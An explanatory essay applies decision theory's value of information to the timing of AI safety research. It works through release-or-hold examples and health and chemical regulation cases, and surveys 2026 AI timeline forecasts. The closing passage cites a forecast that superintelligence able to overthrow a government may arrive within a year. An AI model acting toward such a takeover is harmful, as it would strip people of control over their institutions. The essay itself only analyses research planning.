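# Why Information That Arrives After Key AI Decisions Loses Its Value

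## What information is worth, and why it must arrive before the choice

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, the value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. An oil company can use it to decide whether a geological survey is worth its price, and a clinic can use it to judge how long to test a new drug before switching patients to it. The survey and the trial are valuable only through the drilling and prescribing decisions they inform, so a survey that arrives after the company has drilled is worth nothing to the decision to drill.

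Timing matters in AI research because a study of whether a model is safe, or whether a proposed law would work, can take years, and laboratories, legislators and funders keep making decisions in the meantime. Some forecasters now expect AI to transform the world within the span of a single research project. If they are right, some current research will be finished after the decisions it was meant to inform. The argument rests on mathematics from the 1960s.

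### The formulas

Ronald Howard begins "Information Value Theory" (1966, reprinted in Howard and Matheson 1984) by objecting that Claude Shannon's measure of information, which was designed for communications, depends only on how probable an event is. If losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information by this measure, though nobody with savings to protect would pay the same for both. Howard therefore took the consequences into account and priced a piece of information by how much it adds to expected profit.

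Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, had already set out the general calculation. The decision maker lists the possible acts, the possible states of the world, the available experiments and the results each experiment might give, then assigns probabilities and payoffs. They call choosing an act after seeing a result "terminal analysis", and valuing an experiment before it is run "preposterior analysis". In preposterior analysis, the decision maker works backwards, finding the best act for each possible result and its expected payoff, then averaging those payoffs weighted by the probability of each result.

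Write *a* for an act, *θ* for the true state, *z* for the result of a study, *u* for the payoff and *E* for an average weighted by probability. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the value of learning the truth with certainty before choosing:

$$\text{EVPI} = E_{\theta}\left[\max_a u(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a E_{\theta}\left[u(a,\theta)\right]$$

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the value, before choosing, of a study that can be wrong:

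$$\text{EVSI} = E_{z}\left[\max_a E_{\theta \mid z}\, u(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a E_{\theta}\left[u(a,\theta)\right]$$

The first term in each formula describes someone who learns and then picks the best act, and the second describes someone who must pick one act for all the possibilities. Both terms involve averaging and picking the best act, but in opposite orders. The value comes entirely from being able to pick separately for each thing one might learn.

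No study can be worth more to a choice than that choice's expected value of perfect information (EVPI). People calculate EVPI because it sets this limit, even though no real study reaches it. A study that costs more than the EVPI can be rejected without further analysis. Howard compared his imaginary clairvoyant, who would supply perfect information, to the Carnot engine of thermodynamics, an ideal against which engineers rate real engines.

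His own example is a company bidding for a contract. The company knows neither its own cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1, nor the lowest rival bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2, with every value in each range equally likely. Its best bid is 5/4, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost first would add 1/96 to that profit, while learning the rival's bid first would add 27/96, doubling it. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can then bid just under it or stay out. The same information would be worth a different amount to a company with different options. Learning both the cost and the rival's bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values.

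### A release decision, worked through

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model and can either release it or hold it. (All the numbers here are invented.) Releasing it is worth +10 if the model is safe and −30 if it is unsafe. Holding it is worth 0 either way. The laboratory estimates a 20% chance that the model is unsafe.

Given what the laboratory knows now, releasing the model has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Holding it has a value of 0, so the laboratory should release. With perfect information, it would release in the 80% of cases where the model is safe and hold in the other 20%, for an average of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is therefore 8 − 2 = 6.

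Suppose the laboratory now has a test that catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 100 laboratories in the same position, 80 would have safe models and 20 would have unsafe ones. The test would pass 72 of the safe models and 2 of the unsafe ones, and it would flag the other 8 safe models and 18 unsafe ones.

| Test result | Chance of this result | Chance that the model is then unsafe | Expected payoff of release | Better act |
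|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 74% | 2.7% | +8.9 | Release |
| Flag | 26% | 69.2% | −17.7 | Hold |

If a laboratory releases models that pass the test and holds those that are flagged, it can expect 0.74 × 8.9 + 0.26 × 0, or 6.6. Without the test it could expect 2. The EVSI is therefore 4.6, which is the most the laboratory should give up for the test in money, staff time and delay. This is 1.4 less than the value of perfect information because the test makes mistakes. The laboratory loses 0.8 by holding safe models that are flagged and 0.6 by releasing unsafe models that pass.

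### The same test after the commitment point

The commitment point is the moment after which nobody can change a choice without losing something. In the extreme case, nobody can change it at all. For example, a laboratory might publish a model's weights, the numbers that define it, and strangers might copy them. A test result that arrives the following week is too late to affect the decision to publish.

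In the EVSI formula the instruction to pick the best act now ranges over a list with one item on it, release, so there is nothing to pick. What remains is

$$E_{z}\left[E_{\theta \mid z}\, u(\text{release},\theta)\right] - E_{\theta}\left[u(\text{release},\theta)\right] = 0$$

because the average of the updated expectations always equals the original expectation. In the example, the 74% of cases with a pass contribute +6.6 and the 26% with a flag contribute −4.6. They add up to 2, exactly what release was worth before anyone ran the test. The test is as accurate as it was a week earlier and its subject matters just as much. A laboratory that sees a flag now knows that it should expect to lose 17.7 instead of gaining 2, but it has lost the option of holding, and the whole 4.6 came from that option. (If it can still recall the model at some price, the list of acts is longer than one and part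 of the value can survive.)

*The Value of Information*, a textbook chapter on decision trees, describes a trader who can buy a consignment of metal for resale, but there is only a 50% chance that the government will license the import. Buying at once is worth $1 million on average. Knowing the government's decision immediately, before buying, would raise that to $1.5 million. Waiting for the official ruling would give him the same information with the same certainty, but there is a 70% chance that a competitor would buy the metal in the meantime. That risk reduces the average value of waiting to $450,000, less than half the value of buying at once.

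The chapter then adds a consultant with contacts in the licensing office, whom the trader can hire for $10,000. He correctly predicts 90% of the licences that are granted but only 60% of those that are not. Hiring him gives the trader an expected $1.13 million. A rather unreliable adviser who answers before the metal is gone is therefore worth much more than a perfect answer that may come afterwards.

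### Results that come early and still change nothing

Even information that arrives in time has an EVSI of 0 if no result would change the choice. In the release example, releasing beats holding whenever the chance that the model is unsafe is below 25%, since 10 − 40 × 0.25 = 0. The laboratory starts with an estimate of 20%. Suppose that its only test catches 30% of unsafe models and flags 25% of safe ones. Of 100 models, it flags 6 unsafe and 20 safe, so a flag raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to 23%. That is still below 25%, so the laboratory should release the model whether or not the test flags it, and the EVSI is 0.

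A good test can fail in the same way when the chooser is confident enough. If a laboratory puts the chance of an unsafe model at 1%, a flag from the earlier test, which catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, raises that chance to only about 8%. This is well short of the 25% needed to change the decision, so by its own estimate the laboratory should ignore the flag, and the test is worth nothing to it. A critic who thinks the true chance is 20% would value the same test at 4.6. Both calculations are correct. Some disagreements over whether a safety study is worth doing are probably also about the starting probability or the payoffs, and a quicker study would not settle them.

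Information has no value for a decision if it arrives after the choice or if no plausible finding would change the choice, and in practice the two cases can be hard to tell apart. If executives have promised customers a launch in March and no plausible finding would make them break the promise, they committed to the release on the day they made that promise, whatever the official date of the decision. A researcher who plans to report just before the launch meeting may be months late.

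### Good's theorem

Under standard assumptions, an early result can have no value, but it cannot have negative value. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier. Torsell (2024) retells Ayer's example in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Someone betting on a horse called Eclipse can work out the probability that Eclipse wins given only that the champion jockey will ride him, or given everything they know about the race. If probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence, both figures are correct, and the puzzle is why anyone should prefer to bet using the second.

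Good's answer is that the second makes for better bets, or at least never worse ones. Someone who looks first can choose a different act for each possible result. One of the plans open to them is to ignore the result and do what they would have done anyway, and that plan pays exactly what choosing blind pays. Having the other plans as well cannot lower the best available payoff. In symbols, for any function *f* of an act *a* and a result *z*,

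$$\sum_{z} \max_a f(a,z) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_{z} f(a,z)$$

If *f* is the probability-weighted payoff of act *a* under result *z*, the left side is the value of seeing the result before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. The two sides are equal only when one act is among the best for every result, as with the poor test above.

Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note that stayed in his papers until the philosopher Brian Skyrms found it in 1986. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) later extended the theorem to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light.

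Good's theorem assumes a single agent who maximises expected utility, updates beliefs by the rules of probability and will act on the updated beliefs. It also assumes that the observation costs nothing and does not alter the facts on which the payoffs depend. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false. Wheeler sets out the usual Bayesian reply, which is that the supposed exceptions all contain a hidden cost of learning, and that the problem becomes an ordinary trade-off once this cost is made explicit.

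For a laboratory, the most likely hidden drawback of testing is that a competitor gets ahead. Suppose a rival sees the test under way and rushes to release its own product, so that releasing a safe model is now worth 3 instead of 10. Releasing only if the model passes is then worth 0.72 × 3 − 0.02 × 30 = 1.56, which is less than the 2 from releasing at once without the test. The laboratory would have done better without the test, even though it had no fee and was as accurate as expected. Whether we say that the theorem fails here or that the information was never free, the advice to the laboratory is the same.

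Information also isn't free if waiting for it delays the choice. The theorem compares choosing now with learning first and then choosing, but it assumes that learning takes no time. When the wait is long, or when nobody knows exactly when the deadline is, choosing now can be better.

### What the zero does not cover

Information that arrives too late for one choice may still arrive in time for another. *The Value of Information* includes an exercise on this, in which a manufacturer can spend 25,000 dollars on research with a 40% chance of cutting the set-up cost of a batch of circuit boards by 200,000 dollars. The research will finish too late for the first batch, so it is worth nothing there, but it will be in time for a second if the customer orders one. If the second batch were certain, the expected saving would be 80,000 dollars, so the decision to fund the research depends on the chance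 of a reorder.

The laboratory's late test works the same way. If its next model inherits the same flaw, if there is one, and the payoffs are the same, the result is worth up to 4.6 to the next release decision, less whatever the first release has already revealed. Where the payoffs of several decisions simply add up, and no decision restricts another, the value of a study that reports at time *t* is the sum of its values to the decisions still open at that time:

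$$V(t) = \sum_{d \,:\, t < T_d} \text{EVSI}_d$$

Here *T* with the subscript *d* is the commitment point of decision *d*, assuming nothing can be undone afterwards. Missing a deadline removes one term from the sum. How much that matters depends on the size of that term and of the terms that remain.

Some of the decisions that a late finding can still inform belong to other people. A finding that arrives after one laboratory's launch may still reach another laboratory before its launch, or a legislature while it is drafting a bill. Adding up the value of a finding across such decisions takes some care, because two common measures of that value can disagree. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares these measures, which are the rise in expected utility that information brings and the most one should pay for it. Across different decisions that share a utility function,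 the two are guaranteed to rank sources of information in the same order only if the decision maker is neutral about risk. In one of the paper's examples, they rank the information of two departments in the same organisation in opposite orders over a broad range of attitudes to risk. A funder comparing a study for laboratories with a study for legislators could run into the same problem, and would do best to value each study by the most one should pay for it.

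Late findings also help to assign responsibility. An investigation after an accident can show what a laboratory knew when it released a model, and a court, an insurer or a regulator can use that to decide who pays. Those are later choices, each with its own commitment point. A laboratory that expects an investigation may also be more careful when it releases a model, but that care comes from the prospect of being found out, which exists before the investigators find anything.

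### When transformative AI might arrive

How many terms a slow study loses depends partly on how soon AI becomes much more powerful. Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters choose different levels, so their dates are not directly comparable.

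The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target, rather than a forecast, of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that passes a fixed set of tests including a conversation test and a video game. It was October 2032 for a "general AI system", which must also do physical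 work such as assembling a model car. The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), which asked a panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and, if so, expected it in 2050; the institute's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, said 2047.

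The AI Futures dates have moved a long way in one year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further shortening. The jump in November came mostly from a single report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company, but outsiders cannot check much of their work because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to *The AI safety community is increasingly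 freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026).

Other readers of the same evidence changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns against plans that work only if the crucial events come that soon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the fast forecasts, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google. He argues that the length of real tasks AI can reliably finish at those companies grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

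A three-year study that began in November 2026 would report in late 2029. That is about two years after the AI Futures date for a superhuman researcher, three years before the Metaculus date for a general system, and about two decades before the expert panel's median. None of these dates is a commitment point, but a laboratory would presumably face some of its hardest choices at about the time it could replace its whole research staff with AI.

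## How a study's value falls as it takes longer to report

How much value a study loses by taking three years instead of one depends on when people will make the decisions it could inform. A parliament may have set the date of a vote, a clinic may face the same choice with every new patient, and a laboratory may make its decision at a time nobody can predict. The loss follows a different formula in each case.

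In all the formulas, *t* is the number of years from now until a result is used. It is the sum of the time to report, which runs from starting a study to having a usable result, and the adoption lag, which runs from then until a laboratory, government or funder uses it. A safety study that reports after two years and is adopted three years later has a *t* of 5. Health economists, who have worked out much of the arithmetic of late results, often leave out the adoption lag. Their standard calculation assumes that everyone follows a study's recommendation immediately and fully, as *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021) points out.

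### One decision on a known date

If a single decision has a known commitment point *T*, the value of a study is

$$V(t) = \begin{cases} \text{EVSI} & \text{if } t < T \\ 0 & \text{if } t \ge T \end{cases}$$

If a parliament will vote in three years, a result that is ready after one year is no more useful for the vote than one that is ready a month before it. Working faster therefore adds value only if the team might otherwise miss the vote. If the team would otherwise finish just after the vote, working faster saves the study's whole value.

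Few research teams know exactly when they will finish, so a study's value is its EVSI times the probability of finishing before *T*. Suppose a team plans to finish three months before the vote but has a 40% chance of overrunning by more than that. Its study keeps 60% of its EVSI. If dropping part of the study would reduce the EVSI by a fifth but raise the chance of finishing in time to 90%, the study would keep 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of the original EVSI. The smaller study is better, though it would look worse to a reviewer who ignored the date.

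### A stream of similar decisions

Doctors choose between the same two drugs for one patient after another, and a result that comes too late for some patients can still help the rest. If people make *n* similar decisions a year for *H* years, and the study is worth the same EVSI to each decision, then

$$V(t) = n \times \text{EVSI} \times (H - t) \quad \text{for } t < H$$

The study keeps a share of 1 − *t*/*H* of its value, so every year of delay costs the same amount.

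*Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, a 2025 paper on drug regulation, works through an example with a new treatment. Further research would reduce the expected loss from choosing the wrong treatment from 0.192 to 0.105 years of good health per patient, a gain of 0.087. The research takes two years, after which the decision stays relevant for ten years and affects 5,000 patients. They gain about 435 years of good health between them. At the same 500 patients a year, an instant result would have helped 6,000 patients and gained about 522 years, so the two-year wait costs a sixth of the value. (The paper then subtracts another 127 years of health lost through the delay itself, which leaves 308.)

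### One decision on an unknown date

Often there is only one decision and nobody knows when it will come. A laboratory may release a model because a rival has just released one, and a government may legislate in the weeks after an accident. The value of a study is then its EVSI times the probability that the decision is still open when the result is ready for use:

$$V(t) = \text{EVSI} \times P(T > t)$$

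This assumes that the payoffs, and what the study can teach about them, are the same whenever the decision comes.

The simplest assumption about the date is that, for as long as the decision stays open, there is a constant chance *q* each year that someone will make it. The probability that it is still open after *t* years is then (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *t* times. Let *m* be the median waiting time, the point by which there is an even chance that someone has made the decision. Since (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup> = ½, the formula becomes

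$$V(t) = \text{EVSI} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{t/m}$$

The study loses half its value in each median waiting time, just as a radioactive sample loses half its atoms in each half-life.

| Median waiting time | Chance of the decision each year | Value kept if usable after 2 years | Value kept if usable after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 50% | 18% |
| 4 years | 16% | 71% | 42% |
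| 12 years | 6% | 89% | 75% |

These percentages are averages over possible outcomes. The actual study will either arrive in time and keep all its value or arrive late and keep none. But someone choosing which study to fund has to go by the average, which falls with every month of delay. If the decision date were known, most months of delay would not reduce the study's value.

Assuming a constant chance of a decision is unrealistic when something else has to happen first. A laboratory cannot release a model that it has not trained, and many legislatures vote only when they are in session. Suppose instead that a decision is equally likely to fall at any time between three and five years from now. The median waiting time is still 4 years, as in the middle row of the table, but a study usable after two years keeps all its value instead of 71%, and one usable after five years keeps none instead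 of 42%. The median alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a five-year study is worth starting.

The constant chance also fails, in the other direction, when we do not know how fast events are moving. Suppose the median waiting time is equally likely to be 2 years or 12. A study usable after five years keeps 18% of its value if events are moving fast and 75% if they are moving slowly, or 46% on average. Averaging the two medians first, to 7 years, would wrongly give 61%. Very slow studies keep more of their value under this uncertainty than a single constant chance would suggest. The overall median here is a little over 4 years, and a study usable after ten years keeps 30% of its value, whereas a constant chance with the same median would leave it 20%. Nearly all of that 30% comes from the possibility that events are moving slowly.

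### How health economists count the wait

Before a health service funds a clinical trial, its economists can estimate how many future patients the result will help. They used to multiply the expected value of sample information (EVSI) per patient by the number of patients over the relevant period, excluding only those in the trial. Eckermann and Willan (2008), in *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient*, showed that this counts too many people, because patients treated before the result arrives miss the benefit whether or not they were in the trial. The wait includes the time needed to recruit patients, follow them up and analyse the data.

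Follow-up and analysis take about the same time in a small trial as in a large one, so they lower the value of both. Recruitment takes longer in a large trial if researchers can't enrol patients as fast as new cases appear. For example, suppose 1,000 people a year develop a disease and the treatment decision will stay relevant for ten years. Suppose also that researchers can enrol 200 patients a year, and that follow-up and analysis take two and a half years.

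| Patients in the trial | Years until the result | Patients helped, old method | Patients helped, counting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 | 9,800 | 6,500 |
| 800 | 6.5 | 9,200 | 3,500 |

By the old method, which doesn't count time, the larger trial helps 6% fewer patients than the smaller one, a small loss for much better data. When we count time, it helps 46% fewer, and it would have to be worth almost twice as much per patient to make up the difference. Eckermann and Willan conclude that counting time makes it less likely that any trial is worth running, and that when one is, the best size for it is smaller.

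They assume researchers can work out the length of the wait from the study's design. Hall, Edlin and colleagues (2012), in *Expected Net Present Value of Sample Information*, treated the reporting date as uncertain. Their example is a hypothetical decision on whether Britain's National Health Service should pay for bevacizumab, an antibody drug, for women with an aggressive form of early breast cancer. On the evidence they assumed, the drug would cost an extra £48,619 per patient and add 0.54 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each a year in full health or its equivalent. That is about £90,000 per QALY, more than the service normally pays.

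The proposed trial would split 2,000 patients between standard care and the drug, and would report once 388 had relapsed or died. Hall and colleagues simulated it 10,000 times, month by month, varying the speed of recruitment, the number of dropouts, the relapse rate and the drug's effect. They plotted the reporting times on a scale from 20 to 70 months. They note that, in an unlucky case, such a trial might not report within the drug's useful life.

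A trial that runs until a set number of patients relapse takes longer when the drug works, because fewer patients relapse each month. On the assumed evidence, the health service would refuse the drug. A finding that the drug works unusually well would be the most likely to change that decision, but it would also tend to arrive last. A study that waited for a set number of AI accidents would have the same weakness. If a regulator had banned a system on suspicion, evidence that the system was safe would take longer to collect than evidence that it was dangerous.

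Hall and colleagues found that, wherever the trial was worth running, it was worth less than the ordinary EVSI calculation implied, even if the research were free. At some prices per QALY, the trial's value was negative, which an ordinary EVSI can never be. One reason is that a trial has to give some patients a treatment that turns out to be worse, and their losses count even if the result does not change how later patients are treated. The true figures would probably be lower still, because the calculation left out the time needed to set up the trial and analyse the data, the cost of the research, and the failure of some doctors to act on the result.

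The value of waiting for a result also depends on what people do in the meantime. If the health service offered bevacizumab only inside the trial, the trial had a positive value when a QALY was worth more than £45,000. If the service gave the drug to everyone while the trial ran, that threshold rose to about £60,000. Above £90,000 per QALY, the drug was worth its price on the assumed evidence, so restricting it to the trial quickly became harmful because everyone else went without it.

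Both papers take as given how many years the result will matter. In *The Half-Life of Truth*, Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008) argue that this number is usually a guess that stands in for changes nobody has modelled, such as new drugs, new prices and new evidence. In their simplified model, which includes those changes explicitly, the value of information about a decision can fall over time, but it can also rise, because a new drug may make the choice between treatments harder. The part that today's research can provide tends to fall, because that research is about today's treatments. They admit that modelling these changes is technically difficult.

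A study of an AI model can also lose its value by going out of date. The laboratory may replace the model with one that behaves differently before anyone makes the decision the study was meant to inform. If the finding has a constant yearly chance of going out of date, and the decision has a constant yearly chance of being made, the two rates of loss add up. If the median time until each event is 4 years, a study usable after two years is worth 50% of what it would be worth today, the same loss as from a single event with a median of 2 years.

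In practice, health economists still mostly choose a fixed period. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a 2024 tutorial, gives a usual range of 5 to 15 years and notes that treatments for rare diseases change more slowly than cancer treatments. By the formula for a stream of decisions, a three-year study loses 60% of its value if the decisions continue for 5 years, but only 20% if they continue for 15. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* describes a US pilot scheme for ranking proposed cancer trials that used a 10-year period, counted the time for recruitment and follow-up, and discounted future benefits by 3% a year. At that rate a benefit takes about 23 years to lose half its value, so for a three-year study, missed decisions reduce the value far more than discounting does.

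### Quick weak studies and slow strong ones

A more accurate study usually takes longer, so someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed. In the release-or-hold example, a test that catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones had an EVSI of 4.6. With the same payoffs, a cruder test that catches 75% and wrongly flags 20% has an EVSI of 2.9. (Releasing only the models that pass is worth 0.64 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 4.9, compared with 2 without a test.) Suppose the crude test is usable after one year and the accurate one after five.

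| When the decision comes | Crude test, usable after 1 year | Accurate test, usable after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Known date, in 3 years | 2.9 | 0 |
| Known date, in 6 years | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Unknown date, median 2 years | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Unknown date, median 4 years | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Unknown date, median 12 years | 2.7 | 3.4 |

If the date of the decision is unknown and the yearly chance of it being made is constant, the two tests are equally good when the median wait for the decision is about 6 years. In general, each added delay equal to the median wait doubles how much a slower study has to be worth. With a median wait of 4 years, the accurate test, which takes four years longer, would need to be worth twice as much as the crude one, but it is worth only 1.6 times as much. For a stream of similar decisions, the accurate test is better if the decisions will continue for more than about 12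 years.

Improving the slow test further would help only up to a point, because perfect information in this example is worth 6, about 2.1 times the value of the crude test. So with a median of 4 years, no test that takes more than about 5.2 years can beat the crude one, even if it never makes a mistake. With a median of 2 years, the limit is about 3.1 years.

Chemical regulators face this choice between speed and accuracy on a large scale, because few of the tens of thousands of chemicals in use have had a full toxicity test. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two hypothetical tests of a chemical to which 350 million people are exposed. The quick test takes one year, costs $5,000 and narrows the estimate of the chemical's toxicity to a 10,000-fold range. The thorough test takes five years,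 costs $5 million and narrows it to a 100-fold range. The paper estimates each test's value over 20 years, for a regulator who will restrict the chemical only when fairly sure that the risk exceeds a set target.

If the initial uncertainty spans a 10-million-fold range and the chemical can kill, the thorough test would be worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion if both results were available at once. But waiting for the thorough test costs $13.6 billion and waiting for the quick one costs $2.6 billion, so after the delay the quick test is worth more, at $28.9 billion compared with $23.1 billion. When the initial uncertainty spans only a 100,000-fold range, the thorough test is worth $1.4 billion after the delay and the quick one less than $0.2 billion. The quick result is then too imprecise to add much to what the regulator already knows, and it justifies a restriction in only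 0.1% of cases, compared with 9.6% for the thorough test. The thorough test is also worth much more than the quick one if much of the uncertainty is about how much of the chemical people are exposed to, which neither test measures.

Hagiwara and colleagues correctly emphasise that the quick test gives a better return on investment in almost every scenario, but much of that advantage comes from the test being a thousand times cheaper. With the 100,000-fold range, the quick test returns over 100 times as much per dollar while producing about an eighth of the total benefit. Return per dollar is the right measure for an agency that can spend the savings on testing other chemicals, but total benefit matters more for a laboratory with one dangerous model and enough money to test it.

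The paper also considers a regulator who weighs costs against benefits and is willing to act on a rough estimate. With the widest initial uncertainty, the thorough test is worth *minus* $2.3 billion to this regulator, because controls that already look worthwhile have to wait five years for the result. Even perfect information about the chemical's toxicity would be worth minus $2.0 billion if it took that long. (The formulas earlier in this section never give a negative value, because in them nobody puts off a decision to wait for the study.)

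The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since applied this framework to a real choice of method. Its *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* compared an assessment based on a five-day animal study with a traditional one based on a two-year rodent study. The EPA can finish the shorter assessment in less than a year once the chemical is in the laboratory. The shorter assessment was the better choice in most scenarios, mainly because regulators could act sooner. The agency also reports that the two methods give similar answers, and if so, the shorter one loses little accuracy. The EPA developed the shorter method itself, so independent confirmation would be useful.

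Sometimes a larger study is hardly worth more than a smaller one. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* estimated the value of a further trial of allergy testing for patients whose records say they are allergic to penicillin. A trial of 1,267 people would take 46 months to recruit and have a net value of £241.5 million. A trial of 769 people would take 30 months to recruit and have a similar value. The highest value was £241.7 million, for a trial of 840 people. These figures do not separate the effect of delay from that of cost. But the values are so close that even a small chance of the health service making its decision between months 30 and 46 is a good reason to run the shorter trial.

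A team can also decide during a study when to stop it. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* describes a trial in which researchers analyse the data at intervals and compare the expected value of continuing to the next analysis with the value of deciding now. They count what happens to patients outside the trial while it continues, as well as the cost of collecting more data. By the halving rule, a team facing a decision with a median waiting time of 4 years should continue for another year only if it expects the extra data to raise the study's EVSI by at least 19%. The threshold is 41% for a median of 2 years and 6% for a median of 12 years.

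## The case that slow research will report too late

Some AI safety researchers believe that the most important decisions about AI will be over within a few years, and that much of the research now under way will miss them. Their argument has four premises:

1. Research has practical value only through the decisions it changes.
2. People will make the decisions that matter most for AI's long-run effects before some date, perhaps only a year or two away.
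3. Nobody will be using the study in question by that date, once we add its adoption lag to its time to report.
4. After that date no decision of similar weight will remain open, and nobody will be able to undo the earlier ones.

If all four premises are true, it follows by arithmetic that the study is worth very little. By the time anyone can use the result, the decisions for which it had a large EVSI have dropped out of the sum, and only small terms are left. The premise that research matters only through decisions is close to a definition. (Research also trains people, but they get the training even if the findings are late.) The other three premises are empirical, and someone can accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

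Even if the biggest AI decisions come early, later ones can still be important. Suppose 60% of a study's potential value lies in decisions made before 2029 and 40% in later ones. If the study reports in 2030, it still has that 40%, which may be more than any quick alternative offers. The argument against slow research works only if the later share is close to zero, and that depends on how widely the decisions are spread over time and how far people can revise them.

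The premise about delay also has to be checked for each study. People may be using the results of a six-week test of a new model well before a deadline that a five-year programme would miss, so the argument can count against slow studies but not against research in general.

### Jurkovic's deadline

In December 2024, Nikola Jurkovic wrote in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, which draws on workshops with around 50 participants, that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2027. He defined AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In his scenario, humans do most of the research at AI companies until the end of 2026. From 2027, AI agents make up most of the workforce, and the leaders' main remaining job is to divide millions of agents among different kinds of work. By the end of 2028, humans can no longer contribute to the technical research.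 He therefore advised readers that "the only things that matter are things that need to get done before AGI", since AGI can do the rest.

"AGI can do the rest" is a different reason for dropping slow studies than the one in the four premises. Jurkovic's reasoning holds even if important decisions remain open after AGI, as long as AI can supply the information they need sooner than a human team that started years earlier. A study's EVSI depends on what the decision maker would know without it, and by then that could be a great deal. Someone who expects major choices about AI in 2035 could therefore still decide against a human study due in 2034, but only if they believe that AI will be able to answer the same question and that people will have good reason to trust its answer.

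Jurkovic set an earlier deadline for researchers outside the companies because he expected the US government to take tight control of the leading companies in late 2026. Internal research would then require a security clearance, the gap between public and private knowledge would widen, and outside researchers would probably become irrelevant. By November 2026, this had not happened. The Trump administration was still encouraging the companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and Anthropic had just given outside researchers from METR access to its internal data and staff.

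Jurkovic also tells outside researchers to multiply the importance of their work by the probability that a company will use it. This is good advice, but it would mostly apply even if AGI were 30 years away. Timing matters more for work that succeeds by spreading an idea. A paper proposing a new line of research helps a laboratory only after other people have read it, been persuaded and finished studies of their own. If writing the paper takes one year, persuading people takes another and their studies take two more, the laboratory has nothing to use for four years, even though the author thinks of it as a one-year project. Work meant to change a policy debate has the same problem. If AGI is three years away, such projects make sense mainly for people who already have the attention of those they want to influence.

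His AGI forecast has changed twice. In February 2026 he put his median at the end of 2029, and in a November edit to the same post he changed it to the end of 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. A three-year study that began when he first published would be due in December 2027. By his original forecast, it would finish at about the same time as AGI arrived. By the February forecast it would finish two years before AGI, and by the November forecast it would again finish at about the same time. Anyone who had cancelled or expanded the study at each revision would have wasted a lot of work. It is safer to judge a study against the whole range of possible dates.

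### Whether a forecast is a deadline

The November change came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic, which also persuaded other forecasters that the decisive period might be close. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave three days of talks on the subject that month and then an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Patel's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. (Superintelligence is AI that is much better than humans at almost everything.)

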